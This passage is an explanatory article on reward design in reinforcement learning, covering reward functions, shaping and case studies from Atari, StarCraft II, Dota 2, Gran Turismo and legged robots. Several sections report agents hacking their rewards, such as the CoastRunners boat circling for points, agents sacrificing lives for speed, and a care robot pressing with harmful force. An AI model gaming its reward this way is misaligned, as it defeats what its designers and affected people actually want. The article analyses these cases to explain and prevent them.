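# Reinforcement learning in video games, robotics and chip placement, and how reward design limits it elsewhere

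## What a reward function is and what its designer must supply

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score, the reward. Over many attempts, the program shifts towards whatever earned higher scores, without being shown the right answer. The best-known results of reinforcement learning come from video games and robot control, along with a more disputed one from Google on placing the components of computer chips. In each case, somebody had to write the rule that produces the score, called the reward function, before any learning could start. A few lines of code are enough in some fields, but in others nobody has managed to write a good reward function. It is an open question whether this difficulty or something else keeps the method from spreading.

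### The learning loop

A robot vacuum cleaner learning its way around a flat is at each moment in some state, which consists of its position, remaining charge and dust-sensor reading. It takes an action, such as turning left or driving on, which leads to a new state. The reward function turns what happened into a number, say +1 for each gram of dust collected and −20 if the battery runs out away from the dock. The policy is the learned rule for choosing an action in each state. This set-up is a Markov decision process if the state includes everything about the past that affects what happens next.

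Learning means changing the policy so that the rewards of a whole attempt add up to more. The sum is the return, and it usually counts later rewards for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + γ³Rₜ₊₄ + …

Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot can pick up one gram from the rug now and nothing afterwards, or drive towards the kitchen and collect nothing for three steps, then five grams on the fourth. With γ = 0.9, the return from the kitchen is 0.9³ × 5, about 3.6, compared with 1 from the rug. With γ = 0.5, the kitchen's return falls to about 0.6, so a robot that has learned perfectly chooses the rug.

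The reward function was the same in both cases, so a designer who supplies only a reward function has not fully specified the task. For example, a maze robot that gets +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, earns as much for a slow escape as for a fast one. The rule for ending an attempt and the length of a time step also matter. Researchers often omit these details from their papers. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Only one thoroughly described the reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and step length, and the investigators had to write to the authors for the missing details.

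### Reward and fitness

The vacuum's owner wants a clean flat, which is the task objective. But the reward function counts grams of dust collected, so the robot can get a high reward by repeatedly tipping its bin onto the carpet and vacuuming the dust up again. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that does not serve the task objective.

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) formalized the gap using an analogy with evolution. An animal learns from hunger, pleasure and pain, but natural selection depends on its reproductive success, which it never observes as a signal. The paper likewise distinguishes between the reward that a learner learns from and the fitness that an outside judge uses to score it. The best reward function for a given learner is then the one under which it achieves the highest expected fitness across the environments it might face.

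Later researchers call the search for such a function the reward design problem. In the notation of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods for automating that search, it reads:

R* ∈ arg max E[F(A_M(R))], over all R in 𝓡

The designer chooses a reward function R from a set of candidates, 𝓡. The training procedure A_M uses R to train a policy in environment M, and F measures the fitness of that policy. The designer wants the R that gives the highest expected F. *Eureka* (2023), in which a language model writes the reward code, adds that the designer may be able to learn F only by submitting a finished policy and getting a score back.

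*MLREF* (2026) states the same problem and then claims that the choice of reward function entirely determines the behaviour the system learns. That seems too strong, because the formula also includes the training procedure and the environment, and a weak learner can fail even with a faultless reward function.

In the main experiment of Singh and colleagues, the best reward differed from fitness itself. A simulated creature lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but the creature could not eat while thirsty. The experimenters tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned one number to each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Many beat the best reward based on fitness alone, and every one that did so penalised thirst. The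 best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. The size of that gap mattered a good deal, because rewards that made relief from thirst too attractive produced creatures that drank but did not eat often enough.

A companion experiment showed the same thing more clearly. Food appeared in boxes only after the first 10,000 steps of a creature's 20,000-step life, so the creature could not gain any fitness before then. The best of about 54,000 reward functions rewarded it for opening boxes even while they were empty, so it had learned to open them by the time food appeared.

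These toy worlds are small enough for exhaustive search. The 2009 definition also counts fitness over the learner's whole life, including its early mistakes, which favours rewards that help the learner improve quickly, whereas the formula above scores only the final policy. Still, one clear counterexample shows that copying the objective into the reward is not always the designer's best option.

### Sparse, dense, shaped and proxy rewards

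Designers who depart from the objective usually do so because a reward given only for success comes too rarely. Such a reward is called sparse. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the typical case in robot manipulation, where the reward is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. If an untrained policy succeeds by luck once in a million attempts, it needs a million attempts on average to get its first nonzero reward, and until then it has nothing to learn from. *T1* (2026) describes the same problem in training language models to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal. Under an all-or-nothing reward, an agent that had met several of a task's requirements received the same zero as one that had met none.

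A dense reward arrives on most steps, or at least distinguishes degrees of success. The remedy in *T1* was to reward the agent for each automatic check that its work passed. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) used edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's output into the target. Reward shaping means adding such intermediate rewards to speed up learning. For a robot arm that must lift a cube and hold it for two seconds, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests a reward that sums separate terms for reaching, lifting and holding. The fitness is still just the fraction of tries that succeed, so eight successful holds in ten tries give 0.8.

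*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a review, warns that each term added to shape a reward gives the policy something new to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they leave less room for this. But sparse rewards can still be hacked. One in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* rewarded the model whenever a target sequence appeared anywhere in its output, and the experimenters had to add a length penalty to stop the model from rambling until it produced the sequence.

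A common textbook rule is therefore to reward the outcome the designer wants, not the way to get it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and still lose. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a paper on public policy for reinforcement learning systems, draws nearly the opposite lesson from reward hacking: designers should be specific about how the outcome is achieved. The textbook rule works for chess because any legal way to reach checkmate is acceptable. The paper's advice fits a hospital or a motorway, where many ways to reach a good outcome are unacceptable and the designer has to account for them in the reward or block them by other means.

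When the objective is difficult or impossible to measure, designers use a proxy reward based on something they can measure, such as grams of dust. In chip placement, the proxy reward is the negative of the proxy cost, a weighted sum of estimated wirelength, congestion and density.

The designer must also supply a way to score outcomes. A verifier is a program that checks an outcome, for example against unit tests or an answer key, and turns the result into a reward. A reward model is a learned model that predicts how people or another judge would rate an output. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models, treats the choice between them as fundamental because engineers can trust a verifier in a way that they cannot trust a reward model, which they have to keep monitoring. However, a verifier is only as good as its checks, and passing the tests can be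 a proxy for working software.

A simulator is a program that imitates the environment so that attempts can be made quickly, safely and at little expense. For example, a robot learning to walk may fall thousands of times, and simulated falls don't damage the hardware. But a simulator usually can't copy the physical world exactly, and a policy can come to depend on the simulator's errors.

### The design loop

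Designers rarely get a reward function right before testing it. They propose one, train a policy on it, watch what the policy does, revise the reward and train again. Researchers jokingly call this "graduate student descent", according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* asked researchers who had published driving papers how they had arrived at their rewards, and eight groups described the process. All eight had written some version of a weighted sum of a few quantities, then adjusted the weights or swapped the quantities until the car drove acceptably.

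Small differences between candidate reward functions can greatly change how well the trained policy performs. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reproduces one run in which a language model wrote eight reward functions for the same button-pressing task. All eight were valid code, but the trained policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

The loop also needs someone or something to supply the fitness function F. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), on a car-racing game, points out that supplying F can be as hard as writing the reward. Success may be too vague or too complicated to put into numbers, or each measurement may take a human expert's time. A designer who watches videos and adjusts the reward until satisfied is using a fitness function, but it is in the designer's head, so nobody else can check it.

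Watching an agent's behaviour can fail to reveal a faulty reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, observed that designers write a reward with particular training situations in mind and make sure that it works there. When the robot then meets a new type of terrain, the same reward can produce behaviour nobody intended. They proposed that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, interpret it in light of the situations it was written for, and act cautiously outside them. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes a proof that, for methods that steer a finished language model's outputs towards a proxy reward, true performance first improves and then declines as optimisation continues. A designer who checks only during the improvement could therefore wrongly conclude that the reward works.

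### Five conditions for a usable reward

Put together, these difficulties suggest five things that a designer needs. This is a working list and not an established result.

1. The reward tracks the task objective, so that behaviour which scores higher really is better. This can fail even when the score looks excellent: in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* a simulated care robot did well on the benchmark's reward for scratching a patient's itch and at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.
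2. Scoring is cheap, because training can take millions of scored steps. It fails when every score needs a specialist's judgement or months of waiting for an outcome.
3. The signal is frequent enough to learn from. It fails when early attempts all score zero and no one can find a safe measure of partial progress.
4. Reward errors show before they do harm. It fails when the fault sits in a case that nobody thought to test, like the rather empty road with just two human-driven vehicles on which the autonomous car in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) crashed.
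5. The objective is agreed and stable. It fails when the people affected want different things, or when the domain changes after training; reward design, as *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* notes, takes a stable domain for granted.

The conditions interact. Shaping terms help with the third but put the first at risk. A good simulator helps with both the second and the fourth, which may largely explain why most successes come from fields that have one. The evidence from games, robots and chips, and then from driving, medicine, recommendation and language models, tests the list, which could turn out to be wrong. A field might meet all five conditions and reinforcement learning might still fail there because the learner is too weak or experience too scarce, in which case better reward design would not help.

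### What different kinds of evidence can show

That evidence varies widely in quality. A win against a strong human player is hard to fake because the designer controls neither the rules nor the opponent. But it does not show which part of the system was responsible, and it is weak evidence about tasks that have no built-in score.

For robots, the corresponding test is a trial on hardware, and the amount of testing varies widely. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024) grade published work on six levels, from 0 for simulation only, through laboratory and field conditions, to 5 for use in commercial products. They call the grading partly subjective, because many papers describe a single real-world trial. The levels also don't account for the difficulty of the task, so a high grade can mean a mature solution to an easy problem.

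Independent replication tests whether other laboratories can reproduce a result. When a replication fails, either the original claim was wrong or the replicators lacked something the original work used, and it can be difficult to tell which because papers so often omit reward functions and discount factors. A mathematical proof avoids this ambiguity because it covers every case that meets its assumptions, though it doesn't establish how many real cases meet them.

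Only a controlled experiment can isolate the effect of the reward. Singh and colleagues varied only the reward function, keeping the learner and the range of worlds fixed, so any difference in fitness beyond chance must come from the reward, though the experiment was less realistic as a result. An audit is more realistic but lacks that control. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* used correspondence to audit research practice, and an audit of field use does the same for deployed systems. Such audits can establish what people do and what breaks, as far as people are willing to disclose it, but not what would have happened under a different reward.

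## Video games: results against human players and built-in scores

A video game meets most of the five conditions before anyone writes a reward function. The game program is a simulator, and its rules normally stay the same throughout training. Most games also count points or declare a winner, which gives the designer a number to use as a reward. On many old Atari games, the on-screen score made a good reward with almost no changes, but a racing agent built by Sony needed eight hand-written reward terms, several of which substituted for the judgement of human race officials.

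### Atari and the score on the screen

Between 2013 and 2015, the London laboratory DeepMind developed DQN (deep Q-network) to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s. DQN received the screen image and the score. A neural network estimated the return that would follow each joystick action, and the program took the action with the highest estimate, except for a share of actions chosen at random so that it would try new ones.

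The reward was the change in score, clipped so that any gain counted as +1 and any loss as −1. Clipping let DeepMind use the same learning settings for games that award single points and games that award thousands, but it also changed the task. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) gives the example of Bowling, where a run of strikes leads to one reward of 300 points. Clipping shrinks that reward to 1, so an agent gets more reward by knocking the pins down one by one. In Kangaroo, the agent collected easy points on the first level and never tried to reach the second, possibly because clipping had reduced the larger reward for getting there to 1.

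Training took 200 million frames per game, about 38 days of play at 60 frames a second. The human benchmark was a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) reprints the scores for all 49 games and puts them on the usual scale:

Normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

On Breakout, where the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, random play scored 1.7, the human tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. That puts DQN at 1,327% on a scale where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game about exploring an underground temple, the tester scored 4,367, while DQN and random play both scored 0.

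DQN scored above 75% on 29 of the 49 games, and its developers treated 75% as comparable to the tester. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, overstates this result by crediting DQN with human-level play on all 49. Results also depend on which human is used for comparison. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* replaced the tester's score in the formula with the human world record and tested Rainbow-IQN, a much improved descendant of DQN. The agent's median score was 3.1%, so on half the games it covered about 3% or less of the distance from random play to the world record.

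### When the score hardly ever changes

DQN failed at Montezuma's Revenge because the player needs a long sequence of correct actions to earn the first point. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) says the player must climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder to reach a golden key. Nothing before the key earns a point, and this is only the first of 24 rooms. The joystick allows 18 actions, so if only 20 choices had to be exactly right, an agent acting at random would get them all right about once in 10²⁵ attempts.

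The score in this game is a reasonable measure of success, so it meets the first of the five conditions, but it fails the third. According to a DeepMind post (2020), every deep reinforcement learning agent before that year had consistently failed on the same four games: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Solaris and Skiing. Two remedies for these failures followed.

DeepMind's Agent57 received a bonus, in addition to the game's points, for reaching situations unlike those it had already seen, so it could learn from those bonuses long before it found the key. The box-opening reward in Singh and colleagues' experiments served the same purpose. But an agent that keeps seeking novelty may neglect the score, so Agent57 trained a family of policies, some weighted towards novelty and others towards points, and a separate component learned which to use at each stage. Agent57 beat the human baseline on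 all 57 games of an enlarged Atari test set.

Agent57 needed a huge amount of play to reach its high scores. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) compares its scores after one billion frames and after 90 billion, which is about 47 years of continuous play. On the game Alien, it averaged around 3,100 points after one billion frames and 253,000 after 90 billion. A successor called MEME averaged about 84,000 after one billion frames. The game's scoring was the same for both agents, so MEME's higher score at one billion frames came from its learning method and not from a better measure of success.

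Go-Explore kept the game's score unchanged but altered how the agent searched. It kept an archive of the places it had reached, returned to one of them by restoring a saved copy of the game, and explored from there. A second phase trained a policy to repeat the best routes reliably in the normal game, without restoring saves. In *Go-Explore* (2019), the method averaged 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge without any special knowledge of the game. With some easily supplied knowledge, it averaged 666,474. Its best run completed 1,441 levels and scored over 18 million, compared with the human world record of 1.2 million.

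The designer's knowledge still mattered a great deal here, although none of it went into the reward. The method also relies on returning to a saved moment, which is possible in a simulator but not for a robot in the physical world. A later version therefore learned to travel back to promising places by playing. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes how this agent learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster, because losing a life didn't reduce its score. It then often reached the treasure room at the end of a level on its last life, when a bug in the Atari software stops a player from moving on. The researchers solved this by ending each attempt at the first death, and they left the reward unchanged.

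### CoastRunners: a high score without finishing the race

In all of these games, more points meant better play. OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, found an exception in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets laid out beside the route, not for moving along the course.

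OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) acknowledges that the company's researchers included the game in an internal racing benchmark because they assumed its score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The trained agent found a secluded lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it still scored higher than was possible by completing the course normally, and on average 20% higher than human players.

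This was reward hacking, and the learning method had worked as intended. The fault was a loop that the boat could repeat for points as long as the race lasted. People play racing games to race, so the game's makers had little reason to remove it.

A 2020 DeepMind post on such failures describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best, which shaping can do unless it takes a particular mathematical form (a later section covers the proof). OpenAI's researchers, however, used a score that someone else had written for another purpose, and did no shaping themselves. A team that uses an existing metric from a hospital or a shop is in much the same position.

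OpenAI suggested three remedies: learning from recordings of people playing, having people rate some of the agent's attempts, and inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. It warned that the third could go wrong, because an agent trained on racing games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might treat this as minor even when the stakes are higher. The post reports no tests of these remedies.

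### StarCraft II: a simple reward and a great deal of human data

In a two-player contest, the designer can reward victory itself, so the agent cannot score well without winning. DeepMind did this with AlphaStar, its agent for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each player builds a base, gathers resources and commands an army in real time. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), the reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting, to match the true goal of winning.

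This reward is hard to learn from because it is extremely sparse. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, with roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at every step. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground troops, for example, might do better with aircraft, but its first clumsy attempts with aircraft will lose games, so it stops using them before it becomes any good at it.

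AlphaStar overcame this problem using records of human play. It first learned to imitate players in the top 22% of the ranking from 971,000 recorded games. Once reinforcement learning began, a penalty kept its choices close to those of the imitating policy. The main agents also received extra rewards for following a strategy sampled at random from human games. One reward was based on the edit distance between the agent's build order (its first 20 buildings and units) and the human player's. Another compared everything the two had built over the whole game. Each extra reward was active only a quarter of the time, so the agents also practised without it.

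Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of this help in a smaller experiment, with one map, one match-up and a shorter training run. They rated the agents on the Elo scale, with a program that never acts set at zero. The agent with all the human data reached 1,540, and one trained only by imitation reached 936. The agent with no human data scored 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer opponent. More training might have narrowed the gap, but within that budget a reward that matched the objective exactly was almost no use without the recordings.

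DeepMind had to design the agents' opponents as carefully as the reward. An agent that practises only against itself can cycle through strategies, learning A to beat B, then C to beat A, then B again to beat C. DeepMind therefore trained a league of agents. The main agents played one another and frozen copies of earlier agents, with extra games against the copies that were hardest to beat. Other agents, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses, either in the current main agents or in the league as a whole. In the smaller experiment, adding both types of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

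Full training of AlphaStar's twelve agents took 44 days, with 32 of Google's specialised chips for each agent. DeepMind then entered AlphaStar anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, which chose the maps and opponents. A filter limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds, and it saw the map through a camera view much like a human player's. The final agents won 61 of 90 games, and their ratings put them above 99.8% of ranked players. This is strong evidence of skill against opponents who didn't know they were playing AlphaStar, but Vinyals and colleagues say it doesn't directly measure how AlphaStar would perform against people who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

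### Minecraft: rewards for milestones

Minecraft, a game of digging and building in a randomly generated world, has no winner, so researchers had to pick an objective, and many chose obtaining a diamond. A player must first collect wood, make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone to make a better pickaxe, and then do the same with iron. People who know the game need about 20 minutes on average, or roughly 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, according to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025).

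DreamerV3 was the first program to collect a diamond in Minecraft without copying human players. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced it, and *Nature* published the work in 2025. The program learns a model of how its environment responds to actions and practises largely inside that model, so it needs much less play in the real environment. It learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. In Minecraft, each training run lasted 100 million steps, and the agent received +1 the first time it reached each of twelve milestones in an attempt, from the first log to the diamond.

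*TransDreamerV3* (2025), which describes an attempt to improve the program, says that DreamerV3 collected diamonds "without any human guidance". DreamerV3 saw no recordings of human play, but someone who knew the game wrote the list of milestones, which sets out the steps to a diamond. Without that list, the agent would have faced the Montezuma problem on a larger scale. Milestones suit this task unusually well because each one is necessary for the next, and because each is rewarded only once per attempt, so the agent gains nothing by repeating it. Even so, *TransDreamerV3* notes that DreamerV3 succeeded only occasionally. A better reward would not fix this if the cause is a lack of long-term memory, as the paper suggests it may be.

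By late 2025, the same line of research had moved on to learning without playing the game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* describes Dreamer 4, which trained only on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. It saw raw images, used an ordinary mouse and keyboard interface, and had an hour for each attempt in a new world. It obtained diamonds, though rarely. The motivation came from outside games. According to the paper, it is difficult with a physical robot to keep a half-trained policy safe, reset the scene after each attempt and provide rewards in real time. Recordings avoid the first two problems, but they help with the third only if someone has labeled the events in them, as was the case for the Minecraft recordings.

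### Dota 2: a table of shaped rewards

OpenAI chose not to rely only on wins and losses to train OpenAI Five, its system for playing Dota 2. In this game, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a game often lasts more than half an hour. OpenAI Five controlled all five heroes on a team and learned from scratch by playing against itself, without the recordings of human games that AlphaStar had.

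*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists the rewards used to train OpenAI Five. Winning earned 5, each unit of gold gained earned 0.006, and a hero's own death earned −1. There were also entries for experience, health and destroying enemy buildings. A single event could trigger several rewards, so each entry affected the value of the others. Killing an enemy hero, for example, had a reward of −0.6 because the designers wanted to offset some of the reward for the gold and experience that a kill brings in. A kill that yielded 300 gold earned 1.8 from the gold alone.

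The designers also scaled down every reward except the one for winning as the game progressed. Heroes grow far more powerful over the course of a game, so the later stages produce much bigger rewards, and training would otherwise have concentrated on them and neglected the opening.

The adjustment for teamwork was a weight called team spirit, written τ:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is the reward hero i earned by its own actions, ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes, and rᵢ is the reward hero i receives. If one hero earns 1 and the others nothing, that hero keeps it all at τ = 0, and each of the five gets 0.2 at τ = 1. At τ = 0.3, the hero gets 0.76 and each teammate gets 0.06. The designers ultimately wanted τ = 1 because the goal is for the team to succeed. But when all rewards are shared, it is harder to tell whether a hero's own action or a teammate's produced them. OpenAI started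 with a low τ and raised it during training, which made the reward easier to learn from at first and closer to the task objective later.

OpenAI says it only loosely modelled its reward shaping on the form that leaves the best policy unchanged, and that the guarantee doesn't apply. OpenAI Five could therefore have learned to collect shaped rewards at the expense of winning, like the CoastRunners boat that circled a lagoon for points instead of finishing the race. Its match results suggest that this didn't seriously happen. After ten months of training, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none in April 2019, then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

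Vinyals and colleagues, who worked for a rival laboratory, point out that players in these games could choose from only some of the heroes, that the designers had simplified some rules and hard-coded certain decisions, and that the agents were not limited to a camera view. These restrictions don't make the win over OG a fluke, but OG normally plays with more heroes and the full rules.

### Gran Turismo: putting a price on sportsmanship

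Gran Turismo Sport is a PlayStation racing game known for realistic car physics. In motor racing, pushing others off the road to win is not good driving, and human stewards decide which contacts deserve a penalty. Sony's agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, therefore had to meet a standard that depends partly on human judgment. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, list the terms of its reward function, which they combined in a weighted sum and tuned by hand.

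| Term | What it rewarded or penalised |
|---|---|
| Course progress | Metres gained along the centre line of the track, with nothing paid while off course |
| Off-course penalty | Time off the course, multiplied by the square of the speed (by plain speed at the Sarthe circuit) |
| Wall penalty | Time touching a wall, multiplied by the square of the speed |
| Tyre-slip penalty | Tyres sliding in a direction other than the one they pointed in (not used at Sarthe) |
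| Passing bonus | Metres gained on each nearby opponent, with an equal penalty for metres lost |
| Any-collision penalty | A fixed amount for any contact with another car, whoever was at fault |
| Rear-end penalty | Hitting a car in front, scaled by the square of the difference in velocity |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | A further fixed amount for contact that was probably the agent's fault (Sarthe only) |

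The designers added several entries because a simpler reward had failed or could obviously be exploited. When rewarded only for progress, an agent behind a fast opponent learned to follow it, collecting plenty of reward without risking a crash, so the designers added the passing bonus. They made it symmetric, so that an agent loses reward for falling back. Otherwise, an agent could have collected reward by passing the same car over and over, much like the boat in its lagoon. The off-course penalty rises steeply with speed because cutting a corner at speed can gain a lot of ground.

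Driving fast was the easier part. Using ten PlayStations running up to 20 cars each, Sophy learned within a few hours to get round the track, and within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the human players in a reference database. It then trained for at least nine more days, bringing the total to more than 45,000 hours of driving, to take the last tenths of a second off its lap times. On the Maggiore track, its average lap was about as fast as the best lap recorded by any of more than 17,700 human players.

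Sportsmanship took much more trial and error. The game registered contact between cars but not who was at fault. The designers first tried to infer blame from the situation and penalise only the guilty party. As they tried to model blame more accurately, the stewards and test drivers increasingly judged the resulting policies much too aggressive. For the final races, the designers penalised the agent for every collision, with an extra penalty for those that looked unacceptable. At Sarthe, where speeds are highest, raising the penalty for all collisions made the agent timid, so they added an unsporting-collision penalty to try to curb its aggression without that side effect. Later tests supported the broad penalties, because the agent became notably more aggressive as the researchers removed parts of them.

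Sophy raced a team of four leading Japanese drivers twice in 2021. In July the humans won by 86 points to 70. An earlier account of the project, *Training Champion-level Race Car Drivers Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports that Sophy won two of three races and had a competitive team score. Both descriptions can be true because points also depended on where the other cars finished. In October Sophy won the rematch by 104 points to 52. Wurman and colleagues describe the changes to the rewards between the matches only as "small modifications". The designers also improved the training programme, enlarged the network and brought in a better mix of practice opponents, so the match results can't show what the reward changes contributed.

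The designers also chose the policy that raced by criteria other than its reward. Performance kept fluctuating late in training, so they saved thousands of policies, filtered them by lap times and collisions, and tested the remaining ones in set situations. A committee then studied the rankings and videos, and test drivers reported on how the finalists felt to race against. Even so, in the October race at Sarthe, Sophy's cars received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings.

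Sophy also had tactical weaknesses. It tended to overtake at the first chance, even when that left the opponent room to pass it back, and it fought to get past cars that were about to slow down for a penalty. Its discount factor may have contributed, though Wurman and colleagues don't test this explanation. With a factor of 0.9896 per step and ten steps a second, a reward half a minute away counts for only about 4% as much as an immediate one, which makes it hard to learn to wait.

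### What a match measures

A good match result shows how well a policy plays under particular rules and against particular people. Those conditions can favour the machine in ways that are hard to remove. Sophy knew the exact position and speed of nearby cars, including those behind it, and reacted in under 30 milliseconds, where professional athletes take 200 to 250. Its designers retrained it with artificial delays of up to 250 milliseconds and it still set superhuman lap times, so fast reactions can't be the main reason for its speed on an empty track. However, they tested this only on solo laps, and head-to-head racing may depend more on reactions.

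The result of a match doesn't show how hard the reward was to write. AlphaStar's main reward fits in one line, while Sophy's took months of adjustment with expert drivers, yet both agents beat strong players. The result is also only as reliable as the game's scoring rule. The CoastRunners agent scored 20% higher than human players but never finished the race, and someone had to watch the boat to see the problem.

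A win also doesn't show that the skill carries over to anything else. DQN learned each Atari game in a separate training run, AlphaStar had a separate agent for each of StarCraft II's three races, and Sophy's designers set different reward weights for each track. DreamerV3 comes closest to an exception, because its learning method worked on over 150 tasks with the same settings, but it still learned each task from scratch using that task's own reward.

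Vinyals et al. and Wurman et al. both end their papers by suggesting that their methods could soon matter for real-world systems such as robots and self-driving cars. One referee for Wurman et al.'s paper on Sophy called the results impressive but doubted that they were general or important enough for *Nature*, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. Game results can't show who is right, because the agents train under exactly the same physics and rules as in the final match.

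## Robotics: policies trained in simulation and tested on hardware

Unlike a game-playing agent, a robot policy usually has to work outside the simulator it learned in, on a machine whose motor lag, sensor noise and foot slippage the simulator only approximates. Roboticists call this mismatch the reality gap, and they call making a policy work on the real machine sim-to-real transfer.

Simulators also make rewards easier to write, because the program has the exact speed, position and torque of everything it simulates and can turn any of them into a score. This has worked very well for walking and flying, but less well for handling objects, where contact is harder to simulate and a real robot often can't detect whether it has succeeded.

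### Thousands of simulated robots

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog, to follow a commanded speed and heading over slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles. They simulated 4,096 copies of the robot at once on a single graphics processor. Fifty times a second, the policy received each robot's joint positions and speeds, the motion of its body, the direction of gravity and 108 measurements of the ground around it, and output a target position for every joint.

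The training program updated the policy each time every robot had taken 24 steps, using all 98,304 steps from that round. It made 1,500 updates in under 20 minutes, during which the robots walked for a combined total of about 34 days in simulated time. An earlier learned policy for similar terrain had needed 120 hours of training.

An untrained robot can't climb a 20 cm step, and it learns little from failing over and over. The researchers therefore borrowed levels from video games. A robot that walked off the edge of its patch of terrain started next time on a harder one, and a robot that covered less than half the commanded distance moved down a level. Across the levels, steps rose from 5 to 20 cm and slopes from 0 to 25 degrees. The reward function was the same on every terrain, so the choice of tasks kept the reward signal frequent enough to learn from.

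To prepare the policy for a real robot, the researchers randomly varied conditions in the simulator, a technique called domain randomisation. Each simulated robot had its own friction coefficient, between 0.5 and 1.25. Every ten seconds, a random push changed its speed by up to 1 metre per second. The program also added noise to the sensor readings, including errors of up to 10 cm in the height of the ground. No single version of the simulator is right, but a policy that works in all of them is more likely to work on the real robot, provided that real conditions fall somewhere within the simulated range.

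Where a robot's properties can be measured, measuring them is much better than randomising them in simulation. ANYmal's motors drive its joints through springs, which are difficult to model by hand. Rudin and colleagues therefore followed earlier work on the same robot and used a neural network to predict the torque that each motor command would produce.

The researchers then copied the policy to the physical robot without training it further. The robot walked up and down stairs, but the map of the ground it built from its laser scanner was much less accurate than the simulated one. The errors mattered mostly at high speed, so the researchers capped the commanded speed at 0.6 metres per second. In simulation, the policy had climbed 20 cm stairs almost every time at 0.75 metres per second. The researchers provide filmed examples of the physical robot but no success rates, so it is unknown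 how much worse the policy performed on hardware.

### A walking reward, term by term

The reward is a weighted sum of nine terms. The program multiplies each weight by the length of a time step, so the weights below are effectively rates per second.

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | How closely forward and sideways speed match the command, from 0 to 1 | +1 |
| Turn tracking | How closely the turning rate matches the command, from 0 to 1 | +0.5 |
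| Bouncing | Square of the body's vertical speed | −4 |
| Rolling and pitching | Square of the body's rate of tipping sideways or forwards | −0.05 |
| Joint motion | Squares of joint speeds and accelerations | −0.001 |
| Joint torque | Squares of the torques, summed over the joints | −0.00002 |
| Action rate | Square of how fast the target joint positions change | −0.25 |
| Collisions | Number of contacts by knees or shanks, or by feet against a vertical surface | −0.001 |
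| Foot air time | Time each foot spends in the air, minus half a second | +2 |

Only the first two terms cover the task objective. Both use the function

φ(x) = exp(−‖x‖² / 0.25)

where x is the difference between the commanded and the actual velocity. A perfect match gives 1, an error of 0.5 metres per second gives 0.37, and an error of 1 metre per second gives 0.02. The curve gives a half-trained robot some reward for moving at roughly the right speed, which a simple pass mark would not.

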